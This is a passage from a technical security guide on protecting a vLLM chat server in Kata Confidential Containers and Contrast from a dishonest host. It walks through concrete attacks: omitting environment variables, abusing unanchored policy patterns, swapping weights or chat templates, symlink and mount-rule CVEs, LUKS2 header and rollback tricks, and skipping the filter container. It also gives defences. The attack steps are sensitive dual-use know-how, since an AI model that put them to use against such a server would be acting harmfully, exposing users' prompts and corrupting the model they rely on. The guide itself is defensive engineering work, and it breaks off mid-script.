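Edgeless Systems lists the omission in the last row as a blind spot in Contrast. The host can leave out variables that were present when the owner generated the policy, because the agent checks that the policy permits every variable in the request, but not that the request includes every variable the policy permits. With 20 fixed variables, the host can choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, environments that all fit the same policy and initdata hash.

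This tolerance makes sense for service variables, since the owner can't know which services will exist when the pod starts, but less so for values the owner wrote into the YAML file.

`VLLM_PLUGINS` shows how this can cause harm. vLLM loads no plug-ins if the variable is empty, but it loads every installed plug-in if the variable is missing. Suppose the chat server's image contains a plug-in that the developers use to send prompts to a logging service. In production, the owner turns it off by setting the variable to an empty string:

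1. genpolicy adds `VLLM_PLUGINS=` to the policy.
2. The host removes that entry from its request and leaves everything else alone.
3. The agent checks the remaining variables, finds them all in the policy, and creates the container.
4. vLLM doesn't find the variable, so it loads the logging plug-in.
5. Users' prompts leave the guest.

A verifier would see the right image digest in the policy and the right initdata hash in the evidence. Removing an argument would have failed, because the agent compares the whole argument list.

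Other settings have defaults that an owner may not want:

| Variable and value | If the host leaves it out |
|---|---|
| `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` | vLLM contacts the hub and may download newer weights |
| `VLLM_API_KEY=<key>` | The server accepts requests without a key, unless an argument sets one |
| `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0` | vLLM follows redirects when it fetches images or video |
| `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` | Answers can vary with the other requests in a batch |
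| `REVISION=3a9e...` in Runpod's image | vLLM uses the repository's default version |

The last row is a good reason to avoid variables for settings that vLLM accepts as arguments. With `--revision=3a9e...` in `args`, the agent would reject a request that omitted the flag.

For the rest, the server should refuse to start if a variable is missing. The owner can do this with a short script in the image, used as its Entrypoint:

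```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -eu
: "${VLLM_PLUGINS?is missing}"
: "${HF_HUB_OFFLINE:?is missing}"
exec vllm serve "$@"
```

The `?` makes the script stop if a variable is missing, and `:?` also makes it stop if the variable is empty. `VLLM_PLUGINS` needs `?` because its correct value is an empty string. The script doesn't need to check the values, since the agent has already refused wrong ones. The digest covers the script, and the exact match on the command line prevents the host from skipping it.

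If a variable's value never changes, the script can set it with a line such as `export VLLM_PLUGINS=`, which overrides whatever the host sends. An owner could also write custom policy rules that require certain variables to be present, but a reviewer would have to study those rules separately from the standard ones.

### What patterns let through

A pattern lets the host choose any value that matches it. Even a careful pattern for service variables has to allow any valid address. If the filter container gets vLLM's address from `VLLM_BACKEND_SERVICE_HOST`, the host can supply the address of another server, and the filter will send users' prompts there. The filter should therefore authenticate any server it connects to.

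A service pattern can also match a name that vLLM uses. If the policy allows any name ending in `_PORT` with a value that starts with `tcp://`, the host can send `VLLM_PORT=tcp://10.96.0.15:8000` and stop vLLM from starting. The host gains little from this, since it could refuse to run the pod anyway.

Patterns that owners write themselves can be much worse. An owner who wants to adjust timeouts without generating a new policy might allow any variable matching `^VLLM_.*$`. The host could then use `VLLM_MODEL_REDIRECT_PATH` to change the model or `VLLM_RUST_FRONTEND_PATH` to replace the web server.

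Leaving out the `^` and `$` is an easier mistake to miss. These signs tie a pattern to the start and end of the text, and without them Rego accepts a match anywhere inside it. An owner who uses Runpod's image might write `MAX_MODEL_LEN=[0-9]+` to allow different context limits. That pattern also matches this variable:

```text
VLLM_EXTRA_ARGS=--trust-remote-code --served-model-name assistant MAX_MODEL_LEN=4096
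```

vLLM accepts several served names, so it would treat the last part as a second name for the model. The server would start with remote code enabled, and its replies would still give the name "assistant".

### Secret values in the policy

In the example pod, an exact match on `HF_TOKEN` would put the token from the Secret into the policy, and so into the pod's initdata annotation. Anyone whose role grants `get` or `list` permission for pods could then read the token.

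The host operator could already read the token, because the control plane stores the Secret and the kubelet puts its value into the request. The policy also exposes it to people who can read pods but not Secrets, such as those with Kubernetes' built-in `view` role. A colleague with that role could take the hub token from the annotation and download the owner's private models.

Replacing the token's value with a pattern such as `^HF_TOKEN=.*$` keeps the token out of the policy, but lets the host supply a different one and make vLLM download with another account's permissions. Keeping the token out of the pod specification is safer. A program in the guest can fetch it from Trustee after attestation and pass it to vLLM, so neither the control plane nor the policy contains it.

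## ConfigMaps, Secrets and mounted volumes

A ConfigMap can reach a container as environment variables or as files. A generated policy checks the values of the environment variables. For files, the policy fixes where they appear, but the host can still change their contents.

### How files get into the guest

For small files, the shim sends the agent CopyFile requests. In the example pod, the chat template takes roughly this route:

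1. The kubelet writes the ConfigMap's contents to a directory on the host.
2. The shim sends each file to the agent with a destination path, a size, permissions and the contents. It can split a large file into pieces.
3. The agent collects the pieces in a temporary file. When that file reaches the announced size, the agent moves it to its destination, in a directory set aside for files from the host.
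4. The shim's request to create the vLLM container asks the agent to mount the copy at `/config`.

The fields of the request appear in GCVE's *Kata Container has CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

The host can also share a directory with the guest through virtio-fs. Ordinary Kata guests can use it for volumes, ConfigMaps, Secrets and a container's root filesystem. According to Kata Containers' list of limitations, file sharing is off by default for confidential guests, and Kata instead copies the host's files into the guest when a container starts.

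The host usually attaches large volumes as block devices. The guest mounts the filesystem on each device and reads only the blocks it needs. Kata can pass the mount details to the agent in the request's storage list, where the simplified policy also checks for the image.

| Volume in the pod specification | Usual route into a confidential guest | Who chooses the initial contents |
|---|---|---|
| ConfigMap or Secret | Copied | The host |
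| `hostPath`, a file or directory on the node | Copied | The host |
| Persistent volume | Block device | The host, unless the guest checks them |
| `emptyDir`, a temporary volume | Created in the guest, or an empty disk from the host | Nobody, because it starts empty |

Contrast accepts persistent volumes only as raw block devices, and Edgeless Systems warns that these devices come from the untrusted environment. The example pod lists its weights under `volumeMounts`, which is for volumes that already have a mounted filesystem. To run the pod on Contrast, the owner would have to request a raw block device and have software in the guest mount it at `/models`. The rest of the example assumes the owner has done this.

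A temporary volume can be kept in the guest's memory. *Trust No One*, a Microsoft slide deck by Bombo, describes a disk for data that doesn't fit there. The host creates the disk and the guest then encrypts and formats it, so none of the files on it come from the host.

Even a pod that declares no volumes gets some files from the host, including `resolv.conf`, which lists the DNS servers that programs use to look up hostnames. A host that changes this file can send vLLM to the wrong address, but it could do that anyway because it carries the guest's network traffic. An authenticated connection protects against both attacks.

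### When a ConfigMap changes

In an ordinary cluster, the kubelet updates mounted ConfigMap files while the pod runs. Kubernetes always mounts a ConfigMap read-only, so the container can't write to these files, but the read-only mount doesn't restrict the host.

The kubelet updates a mounted ConfigMap or Secret by replacing the files instead of editing them, so a program watching a file sees a deletion and must start watching again, as the software blog ahmet.im explains. With virtio-fs, the Kata agent also has to poll the shared directory to notify the program of changes, and it does this only for mounts of up to eight files and 1 MB. Larger mounts still receive the new contents, but the program isn't notified.

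Confidential guests behave differently because they work from copies. According to Kata, later changes to a `hostPath` file don't reach the copy in the guest. The same may be true of ConfigMaps, but an owner shouldn't rely on this for security, because a dishonest host can send another CopyFile request for the same path. The generated rule doesn't limit when or how often the host can do this.

The timing hardly matters for vLLM because it reads most of these files only at startup. If someone edits the ConfigMap that holds the chat template, the host can restart the pod. vLLM then uses the new template, while the image digest, policy and initdata hash stay the same.

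### What an inference server reads

Most of the settings that determine a model's answers can come from files like these:

| File | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Weight files | The model itself |
| `config.json` | Architecture, quantization and any `auto_map` code |
| `generation_config.json` | Sampling defaults and the limit on answer length |
| Tokenizer files | How text becomes tokens, and often the chat template |
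| Chat template | The prompt the model receives |
| vLLM's YAML file | Every option missing from the command line |
| Adapter folder | Changes to the model's behavior |
| Python modules | The server's code |

The last row applies if a volume covers a directory from which Python imports code. An owner might set up such a mount to repair a bug in vLLM without building a new image:

```yaml
volumeMounts:
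- name: hotfix
  mountPath: /opt/vllm/patched_modules
```

When Kubernetes mounts a volume at a path that exists in the image, the volume hides the image's files at that path. The image digest still covers the hidden files, but Python no longer reads them. The owner's YAML file includes the mount, so the policy that genpolicy generates from it permits the mount, and the host can put its own code in the volume.

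Mounting just one file would reduce the exposure a little. Kubernetes has an option for this, `subPath`, but Kata doesn't support it, so the owner has to mount a whole directory.

### Same path, different weights

A policy has to describe each mount the container may have. For the chat template, a simplified entry might look like this:

```rego
"mounts": [
  {
    "destination": "/config",
    "source": "^/run/kata-containers/shared/containers/[a-z0-9]{64}-[a-z0-9]{16}-config$",
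    "type": "bind"
  }
]
```

The source is a pattern because the owner can't predict the identifiers Kata puts in the path. The agent refuses a mount if the policy doesn't list its destination or if its source is outside the expected directory. The entry doesn't restrict the contents of `chat.jinja`.

In its note on Contrast's missing volume checks, Edgeless Systems singles out ConfigMaps and Secrets, perhaps because owners write those themselves and may assume Contrast protects them.

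In current versions of Kata, an owner can't write a custom CopyFile rule that checks a regular file's contents, because the agent removes them before it passes the request to the policy engine. According to a comment in the code, this saves work and protects the engine. Earlier versions passed the contents along, so a rule could in principle have compared a small file with an expected value. Such a rule could never have checked weights on a block device, because vLLM reads them straight from the disk and the host makes no request to the agent that a policy could check.

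Suppose the host replaces the files in `/models/large` with those of the small model and starts the pod with argument list A:

| What a verifier or client might compare | Honest host | Dishonest host |
|---|---|---|
| Image digest | As published | As published |
| Arguments | List A | List A |
| Environment variables | As the policy requires | As the policy requires |
| Mount path | `/models` | `/models` |
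| Initdata hash | As expected | As expected |
| Model name in replies | `assistant` | `assistant` |
| Model that answers | Large | Small |

The host gets the effect of list B without changing an argument. It could also fine-tune the large model to recommend certain products and put the fine-tuned version on the disk. A client would find this much harder to notice than a switch to a smaller model.

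### The CopyFile flaw

The host's control over file contents is a documented limit of the design. In April 2026, Kata's maintainers disclosed a bug, CVE-2026-41326, that also let the host control where the files went.

The generated CopyFile rule checked only the destination path, comparing it with the permitted directory. But CopyFile can also create a symbolic link, a filesystem entry that points to another path. For a link, the contents field holds that target path, which the rule didn't check. A host could therefore use a link to write outside the permitted directory, including into the files of a container image.

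This undermines the image digest as well as the mounts, because the host can overwrite a program in the image after the guest has downloaded the right image and checked its digest. The altered program could read users' prompts and send them out of the guest. The affected versions are Kata from 3.4.0 up to but not including 3.29.0, and Confidential Containers from 0.9.0 up to but not including 0.20.0 (NVD, 2026). Three people reported the flaw independently.

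Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-41326*, reproduces the fix. It adds three conditions for symbolic links:

- A link can't sit directly in the top level of the shared directory.
- Its target can't contain `..`, which would lead to a parent directory.
- Its target must be a relative path.

ConfigMaps and Secrets still work under these rules, although Kubernetes uses links inside them. A typical link leads to `..data/chat.jinja`, which the rules allow because `..data` is an ordinary name that starts with two dots. The new rule also blocks special files such as sockets. Some unusual mounts that need other links no longer work.

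The fix is partly in the agent and partly in the policy, so upgrading only one of them isn't enough. Judging by the patch, the combinations work out like this:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Vulnerable | Still vulnerable |
| New policy | Refuses all copied files | Fixed |

An old policy still checks only the destination path, even with a new agent. The owner therefore has to generate a new policy after upgrading, and verifiers have to stop accepting the old initdata hash. Using a new policy with an old agent is safe, but the pod probably fails to start, because the new rule requires a file type that the old agent doesn't supply and so rejects every file.

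Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326* gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and offers no workaround that meets the company's criteria. NVD rates the effect on integrity as low, so its score is 8.2. Red Hat's rating seems more accurate, since the host can replace programs inside the guest. Fedora did not react quickly, as the ticket for its package, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326 kata-containers* (2026), still had the status "new" in August.

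Contrast had the same problem because it generates policies from the same rules. Its advisory, GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255, appears in Corgea's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks*. An attacker needs a process on the host that can connect to the agent, which every host operator can arrange. The result is "a full guest takeover", according to the advisory. Version 1.19.1 fixes the problem, and owners who can't upgrade can pass a corrected rule to Contrast's tool.

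### Flaws in the mount rules

CVE-2026-77176, disclosed on 20 August, was a flaw in the rules for creating a container. Huber (2026) says these rules didn't validate mounts and storage strictly enough. A malicious host could mount paths from a container's filesystem over sensitive locations or supply its own content.

A request contains storage entries for several purposes. Some tell the guest to download an image, and others provide volumes. The title of the fix, "don't match image pull storages to mounts", suggests that the old rules accepted an image-pull entry as the match for a mount that should have required a volume entry.

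Even if all the chat server's weights are in the image, the host could change which weights the server loads if it can mount another directory over `/models/large`. The exact match on the arguments wouldn't prevent this, because the path stays the same.

According to the announcement, the fix was due in Kata 4.1.0. The CopyFile fix in 3.29.0 doesn't cover this fault, and OSV's *CVE-2026-77176 affecting package kata-containers 3.32.0.kata0-2* (2026) lists a later package in Microsoft's Azure Linux as affected. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77176* (2026) gives a severity of 8.1. Since the fault is in genpolicy's output, owners will again need to generate new policies.

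An earlier bug in Contrast caused its policy generator, genpolicy, to permit a mount that the owner had not specified. An image's configuration can contain a `VOLUME` entry, which marks a directory for data that should outlive the container. According to the security company Miggo, if the pod specification had no volume for that directory, genpolicy permitted a mount from the host. The host could then add files to the container. Since version 1.9.1, Contrast's tool stops with an error in this case and makes the owner choose a volume, such as an `emptyDir`.

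Installing all these fixes still leaves the documented gap. According to Contrast's advisory, its fix doesn't make content from the host trustworthy. The fixes keep the host from writing into the image or adding mounts the owner didn't approve, but the host can still put the small model in `/models/large` or an extra instruction in `chat.jinja`.

### Protecting small settings

The cheapest remedy is to stop using files for short settings. vLLM's `--chat-template` argument accepts the template itself as well as a path, so the owner can write it in the pod specification:

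```yaml
args:
- /models/large
- --served-model-name=assistant
- "--chat-template={% for m in messages %}...{% endfor %}"
```

The agent's exact match now covers every character of the template. Linux normally limits a single argument to 128 KiB, which is enough for most templates. The main drawback is that each edit requires a new policy.

A variable works too, if the image has a start script that writes it to a file:

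```sh
: "${CHAT_TEMPLATE:?is missing}"
printf '%s' "$CHAT_TEMPLATE" > /tmp/chat.jinja
exec vllm serve "$@" --chat-template=/tmp/chat.jinja
```

The first line is necessary because the host can omit variables. The owner can still keep the template in a ConfigMap if the pod receives it as a variable and the ConfigMap is among the files given to the policy generator. The policy check then rejects a changed value.

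If a setting rarely changes, the owner can put the file that contains it in the image. Reviewers may find this easier to review than a policy with a long template, but the owner has to build and publish a new image for each change. Initdata can also hold small files, but the owner would need a way to pass them to the vLLM container.

None of these places is suitable for a password or key, since people other than the owner can read what is stored there. Confidential Containers offers sealed secrets instead. The Kubernetes Secret contains an encrypted value or a reference to a key server, and software in the guest obtains the real value after attestation, so the host can carry the Secret without learning that value.

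If the pod mounts a sealed secret as a file, the host may be able to substitute an ordinary file containing a value it chose, because the policy doesn't check the file's contents. The host could replace an API key this way and then use its own key to send requests to the server. If a substitution would cause harm, the program in the guest should fetch the value directly from the key server.

### A hash tree for the weights

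An argument or initdata can hold a hash of the model weights, but the weights themselves are too large. Tinfoil (2026), which runs AI models in confidential virtual machines, describes Modelwrap, a tool that uses dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that checks a read-only disk as programs read it.

Modelwrap prepares the disk in these steps:

1. It downloads one commit of a model from Hugging Face and checks the files against the hub's checksums.
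2. It puts the files in a read-only disk image, arranged so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same bytes.
3. It divides the image into blocks of 4 KB and hashes each block.
4. It packs 128 of these hashes into a new block, hashes that block, and repeats this until a single root hash remains.

Changing any bit of the weights changes the hash of its block and every hash above it, up to the root. Tinfoil passes the 32-byte root hash to the guest on the kernel's command line, which the processor measures at launch, so the attestation evidence covers it.

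When vLLM reads a block, the kernel hashes it and checks the hashes up the tree to the root. If a hash doesn't match, vLLM gets a read error. This also detects changes the host makes to the disk after the server has started, and vLLM needs no modification.

The size of the tree follows from its shape. For n data blocks, it takes about

n/128 + n/128² + n/128³ + … = n/127

extra blocks, or 0.8%. Tinfoil measured the same figure. For a 140 GB model, the tree adds about 1.1 GB.

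Building the image takes longer for larger models, but the owner does this only once for each version:

| Model | Size | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The larger delay comes when the server starts. With a fast local disk and no data already in memory, loading took about 80% longer with dm-verity. At a disk speed of 5 GB per second, a 140 GB model would take 50 seconds to load instead of 28. Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to read about 35% faster with dm-verity, which would cut the loading time to roughly 37 seconds. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, vLLM no longer reads the disk, so there is no further slowdown.

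These are the vendor's own measurements. The relative slowdown should be smaller with network storage, where the kernel spends more time waiting for data, and larger with faster disks. For a server that runs for days, knowing which weights it loaded is worth an extra 22 seconds at startup.

In a Kata pod, the owner would have to put the root hash somewhere the host can't change it, such as initdata or an approved argument. A program in the guest would then have to open the disk with that hash before vLLM starts. This program should be separate from vLLM, because opening the disk takes more administrator rights than an inference server should have.

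### Hashing the files before loading

An owner who doesn't want to set up dm-verity can include a list of file hashes in the image and have a start script check the weights against it before starting vLLM. This isn't safe if vLLM then reads the files from the disk again, because the host controls the disk and can return the right bytes for the check and different ones to vLLM. Tinfoil gives the same reason for not relying on signatures that a program checks only once.

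The script has to copy the files to storage the host can't change, check the copies, and load those:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -eu
cd /models/large
while read -r hash file; do
  cp --parents "$file" /verified/
done < /etc/weights.sha256
cd /verified
sha256sum --check --strict /etc/weights.sha256
exec vllm serve /verified "$@"
```

Here `/verified` is an empty temporary volume in the guest's memory. The script copies only the files on the list because `sha256sum` doesn't check files it has no hash for. If the script copied everything, the host could leave the listed files unchanged and add a Python module or a weight file in a format that vLLM loads in preference to others.

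The disadvantage is that the copies take up as much guest memory as the model itself, so a 140 GB model needs 140 GB in addition to whatever vLLM uses while loading. vLLM also can't start until the script finishes hashing, which takes 70 seconds for a model of that size at 2 GB per second. This approach is reasonable for a small model because it needs no special disk format or administrator rights, but dm-verity is better for a large one.

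### Why encryption is not enough

Owners often encrypt weights to keep them secret from the host. Common disk encryption doesn't guarantee that the disk has the right contents, even if the host doesn't have the key.

AES-XTS, a standard disk encryption method, encrypts data in 16-byte blocks without increasing its size. This leaves no room for a checksum, so altered data decrypts without an error. If the host changes one encrypted block, the guest reads 16 random bytes, or eight random weights in a BF16 model. The host can damage the model this way, but it can't choose the new values.

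Authenticated encryption adds a tag to each section of the disk. The guest calculates the tag from the data and the key, so the host can't produce a valid tag for altered data, and reading a changed section causes an error. Edgeless Systems' *Set up encrypted persistent storage* describes how software in a Contrast guest derives the key from a secret that the pod receives after attestation, then sets up an encrypted disk with integrity protection. The tags take up space, so the disk has to be at least 17 MiB.

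Tags also slow reads and writes. Constellation, another Edgeless Systems product, encrypts disks without integrity protection by default "for performance reasons" and offers protected storage as an option. This default is fine for an owner who worries only about disk theft, but not for one who wants to know which weights are on the disk.

LUKS2, the usual Linux format for encrypted disks, stores the settings for decrypting a disk in a header at the start of the disk. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reports that eight confidential-computing systems trusted this header although the host could edit it. The header can specify a cipher that does nothing, so a guest could open an unencrypted disk as if it were encrypted and write its secrets there.

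The same flaw allowed a host to supply files, as Tenable notes for dstack, another affected system. In the chat server's case, the host could supply model weights of its choice on a disk that appeared to open with the owner's key. Seven of the affected systems, including dstack, had patches by the end of October 2025, and Contrast published its own advisory. Confidential Containers' persistent storage was still in development at the time.

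Trail of Bits recommends that the guest copy the header into protected memory, then check a keyed hash of it before opening the disk. The copy prevents the host from changing the header between the check and its use. A guest can instead check that every setting in the header is safe, or include the header in the attestation evidence.

### Old data with a valid key

Authenticated encryption does not stop the host from restoring an old copy of a disk that the owner has updated in place. Suppose the owner writes version 1 of the large model to an encrypted disk in March and replaces it with version 2 in June, using the same key. The host keeps a copy of the disk from March and restores it in July. The key is still correct and every tag is valid, because the guest wrote that data. vLLM then loads version 1, which may have a weakness that version 2 was meant to remove.

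The host can also restore individual sections of the disk to an earlier version. The tags don't prevent this either, since each one covers only its own section and the host restores the tag along with the data. The disk may then hold a mixture of two versions that the owner never tested together.

| What the host does | Encryption only | Encryption with tags | dm-verity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the weights | Prevented | Prevented | Possible |
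| Changes some data | Random values | Read error | Read error |
| Restores an old section | Accepted | Accepted | Read error |
| Restores the whole old disk | Accepted | Accepted | Read error |

The last column assumes that the guest knows the root hash of version 2. It identifies one exact version, whereas encryption with tags shows only that someone with the key wrote the data at some point. An owner who prefers encryption with tags can use a new disk and key for each version and have the key server stop releasing the old key.

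Weights that must stay secret need both encryption and a hash tree. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) can encrypt an image that already contains its hash tree, so the guest decrypts each block and then checks it. The guest also takes the hashing and encryption settings from its own code and from attested values, and ignores any stored on the disk. A host that edits the settings on the disk, as in the LUKS2 attack, therefore gains nothing.

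## Sidecars, init containers and added processes

Even if the owner has fixed vLLM's arguments and environment variables and protected its weights with dm-verity, another program in the guest could still rewrite users' prompts before they reach vLLM, or read them from its memory. The host could also leave out a program that the owner wanted, such as the chat server's filter.

### How containers join a pod

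The owner's file for the example pod lists vLLM and the filter, but an ordinary cluster may add more containers when the owner submits the file. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains that administrators can set up mutating webhooks, which are admission controllers that run as web services.

Istio, a service mesh (software that encrypts and routes traffic between services), uses a webhook to add its proxy to pods. Istio's *Installing the Sidecar* explains that after an administrator labels a namespace (a named group of Kubernetes objects) to turn this on, new pods in that namespace get the proxy. According to the same page, the Deployment, the object from which Kubernetes creates the pods, does not change, so someone who reviews only the Deployment will miss the extra container. Dynatrace, a monitoring company, uses a webhook to add an init container, which runs before the main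 containers and normally exits when finished.

An administrator can also add a container to a pod that is already running. The `kubectl debug` command starts an ephemeral container, a temporary one for troubleshooting. Kubernetes' *KEP-277* contrasts it with `kubectl exec`, which starts a process in an existing container. `kubectl exec` can run only programs that the container already has, while `kubectl debug` lets the administrator choose a new image, which can include a shell even if vLLM's image has none.

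A container added with `kubectl debug` appears in the pod's status, but a process started with `kubectl exec` does not. A dishonest host can bypass both commands by sending the same requests to the agent through containerd or the shim, and the API server then has no record of them.

The agent receives an `ExecProcessRequest` for `kubectl exec` and a `CreateContainerRequest` for any new container, however it joined the pod. Red Hat tells owners to disable at least `ExecProcessRequest`, but that alone wouldn't stop cluster administrators from using `kubectl debug`.

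### What containers in a pod share

Confidential Containers protects the pod as a whole so that its containers can exchange data without sending it outside the guest. If each container had its own guest, the containers would have to encrypt that traffic. But containers that share a guest have less protection from each other.

| What they share | What an added container could do with it |
|---|---|
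| Network address and ports | Call vLLM directly, or intercept its traffic |
| Shared memory | Read or change data that programs exchange there |
| Any volume that both mount | Replace adapters, templates or weights |
| Visibility of processes, if someone enables it | Stop vLLM, or reach its files |
| Attestation evidence | Obtain secrets meant for the pod |

The last row follows from how programs in the guest get secrets. In Confidential DevHub's *Custom initdata*, part of an OpenShift workshop, a process in the application container gets a secret from `127.0.0.1:8006`, where software in the guest passes on secrets from Trustee. All containers in a pod share this loopback address, which leads back to the same machine, so an added container could presumably make the same request. Trustee would not detect anything unusual, because the evidence describes the guest and not the container that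 made the request.

A malicious proxy could intercept traffic the way Istio does. Istio adds an init container that changes the pod's network rules to route traffic through its proxy, without any change to the application. If the filter and vLLM exchange unencrypted messages inside the pod, a malicious proxy between them could add an instruction to every prompt and edit every answer. It could also adjust the token count in each reply so that a client couldn't use the count to detect the added text.

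A malicious init container could replace files before vLLM starts. If it mounts the weights volume with write access, it can put the small model in `/models/large`. dm-verity prevents this for the weights, but not for a writable adapter folder.

Altering a running server takes more access. EnterpriseDB's *Debugging processes across container boundaries on Kubernetes* (2025) describes `kubectl debug` options that create a privileged process and let it see the processes of a chosen container. Such a process could read prompts from vLLM's memory or change the code there.

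### What the policy refuses

The simplified policy for the chat server has entries for vLLM and the filter, and it refuses `ExecProcessRequest`. The agent would treat these requests as follows:

| Request from the host | Result |
|---|---|
| Create a proxy from another image | Refused, because no entry has that image |
| Create a container from vLLM's image that runs `/bin/sh` | Refused, because the command line differs |
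| Run `/bin/sh` in the existing vLLM container | Refused, because `exec` is off |
| Create a second copy of the filter | Accepted, because the rule doesn't count containers |
| Create vLLM but not the filter | Accepted, because the rule checks each container separately |

The first two rows also apply to containers added by webhooks or `kubectl debug`, since every new container needs the agent's approval, whoever requested it. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot common issues with confidential containers* lists the equivalent error on Azure Container Instances as "create_container not allowed by policy".

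An owner can make exceptions for `exec`. Confidential DevHub shows a rule that allows two exact commands. One prints the kernel version and the other fetches a secret from Trustee. A version for the first command alone could look like this:

```rego
ExecProcessRequest if {
  concat(" ", input.process.Args) == "uname -r"
}
```

This is less strict than it looks because it ignores the environment variables in the request. If the container also mounts a volume of adapters that dm-verity doesn't protect, the host could put a library there and request `uname -r` with `LD_PRELOAD=/adapters/spy.so`. The loader would then run that library before `uname` starts. The owner can prevent this by applying the earlier `allowed_variable` test to `exec` requests too.

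The command that fetches a secret is fine for a demonstration but not for production, because the host relays its output to the administrator's terminal and can therefore read the secret.

Each exception also changes the initdata hash. In the workshop, the security team adds the new hash to the values that Trustee accepts, alongside the old one. Trustee then releases secrets under either policy until someone removes the new hash, a step that is easy to forget after a debugging session.

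Edgeless Systems' *Advanced debugging* describes two steps for enabling Contrast's debug shell. The owner first loosens the policy settings for `exec`, input and output, then regenerates the files with a flag that adds a debug container. The flag also writes `contrast.insecure-debug` into initdata, so a verifier can detect debug mode from the evidence.

### Adding containers before generating the policy

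The agent doesn't distinguish useful proxies from malicious ones, so if a webhook adds Istio's proxy after the owner generates the policy, the agent blocks the proxy's creation. A webhook can also break the vLLM container by adding an extra mount or an unexpected environment variable.

The owner sees a message such as "CreateContainerRequest is blocked by policy". Edgeless Systems lists two likely causes: someone edited the YAML file without updating the policy, or the versions of Contrast's components don't match. An attack would produce a similar message, so an owner who routinely generates a new policy whenever the message appears may approve the attacker's container.

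Added containers therefore have to be in the file before the policy generator reads it. Edgeless Systems' *Generate initdata annotations and manifest* describes how Contrast's `generate` command does this:

1. It adds the Initializer, a container that handles attestation and fetches the pod's certificate, to every pod that uses Contrast's runtime class.
2. It adds a service-mesh container to pods whose owner has configured one.
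3. It generates policies that cover the added containers and attaches them to the pods in initdata.

For the chat server, the second step would add roughly this:

```yaml
initContainers:
- name: contrast-service-mesh
  image: ghcr.io/edgelesssys/contrast/service-mesh-proxy@sha256:8750...
  restartPolicy: Always
  env:
  - name: CONTRAST_INGRESS_PROXY_CONFIG
    value: "chat#8080#false"
  securityContext:
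    privileged: true
```

With `restartPolicy: Always`, this init container keeps running as a sidecar. It is also privileged because it has to change the network rules, so the owner has to trust its image as much as vLLM's.

An owner who prefers Istio can do something similar with `istioctl kube-inject`, a command that writes the proxy into a YAML file. The owner can run it on a trusted machine, pass the result to genpolicy and turn off automatic injection for the pod. This works only if genpolicy supports everything that Istio adds.

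The remaining difficulty is coordinating upgrades. In an ordinary cluster, a platform team can upgrade the proxy in every new pod by changing one webhook. With policies, each upgrade's new image digest means that every owner needs a new policy and every verifier needs a new hash.

Troubleshooting also becomes harder. According to Microsoft, developers on Azure Kubernetes Service must change the policy and redeploy to use `exec` or an ephemeral container. If vLLM starts giving strange answers after running for three days, the redeployed pod may no longer have the problem.

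### When the filter never starts

A policy lists the containers the host may start, but doesn't force the host to start them. Edgeless Systems says containers under Contrast's policies "can be started in any order, or be omitted entirely".

Suppose the chat server's filter listens on port 8080 and forwards requests to vLLM on port 8000. The host can bypass it like this:

1. The host starts the guest with the owner's initdata, so the evidence has the expected hash.
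2. It asks the agent to create the vLLM container with argument list A. The request matches the policy, and vLLM starts.
3. It never asks for the filter.
4. It sends clients' connections to port 8000 instead of port 8080.

vLLM then answers without any filtering. The attack requires vLLM to accept connections from outside the pod and to complete the client's encrypted connection, for example because both containers have the same certificate. The image digest, arguments, variables and weights are all correct.

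The agent can't prevent this by refusing a request, because the host never sends a request to create the filter. A policy that tracked earlier requests could block the creation of vLLM until the filter existed. Even then, the filter might crash after vLLM starts, or the host might stop it.

In an ordinary cluster, the kubelet runs init containers first, including sidecars with `restartPolicy: Always`. The kubelet belongs to the host, so a dishonest host can ignore this order. If a pod has an init container, a filter and a server, and the host starts each at most once, it can choose among

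3 + 3×2 + 3×2×1 = 15

sequences, counting those that leave out one or two containers. The owner may have intended only one of them.

How much harm a missing init container causes depends on its task:

| Task of the init container | If the host skips it |
|---|---|
| Fetch the key to encrypted weights | vLLM can't read the weights |
| Open the dm-verity disk and mount it for vLLM | vLLM finds no model |
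| Check the hashes of files that vLLM can already read | vLLM loads unchecked files |

An init container should therefore supply something that the server can't start without. Confidential DevHub's *Attestation* gives an example of an init container that fetches a decryption key and saves it on a volume shared with the application. Contrast's Initializer can also set up an encrypted disk, according to Edgeless Systems' *Initializer*, and the application can't access the disk without the Initializer.

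A task that only checks something is safer in the start script of the server's own container, where the earlier script for hashing the weights runs. The host can't start vLLM without running the start script.

### Making vLLM depend on the filter

The simplest remedy is one more argument for vLLM:

```yaml
args:
- /models/large
- --served-model-name=assistant
- --chat-template=/config/chat.jinja
- --host=127.0.0.1
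```

vLLM now accepts connections only from inside the pod. The filter can still reach it, but clients can't, so the service stops working if the filter is missing. The exact match on arguments keeps the host from removing the setting. Any other proxy in the pod could still forward requests to vLLM, so the owner has to check that only the filter does.

Contrast handles the same problem for its own mesh container with a firewall. Edgeless Systems' *Service mesh* describes a program in the guest that blocks all incoming connections before the Kata agent starts. The block stays until the mesh is ready, so nobody can connect if the host leaves out the mesh container. In an earlier version, Edgeless Systems told owners to inspect the firewall rules at startup or handle encryption in the application.

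The firewall doesn't check whether the owner's filter is running. If the host starts vLLM and the mesh container but not the filter, access to vLLM depends on the mesh configuration. The entry `chat#8080#false` lets clients connect to port 8080 without a certificate. If the host redirects them to port 8000, the proxy requires a certificate that ordinary users don't have. But if the owner also opened port 8000, perhaps for testing, users' requests would reach vLLM unfiltered. Other workloads in the same Contrast deployment do have certificates, so they may be able to bypass the filter even if the owner didn't open port 8000.

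A stronger remedy makes the filter prove its presence on every request. When the filter starts, it writes a random key to a temporary volume in the guest's memory. vLLM's start script waits for that key:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -eu
until [ -s /handshake/key ]; do sleep 1; done
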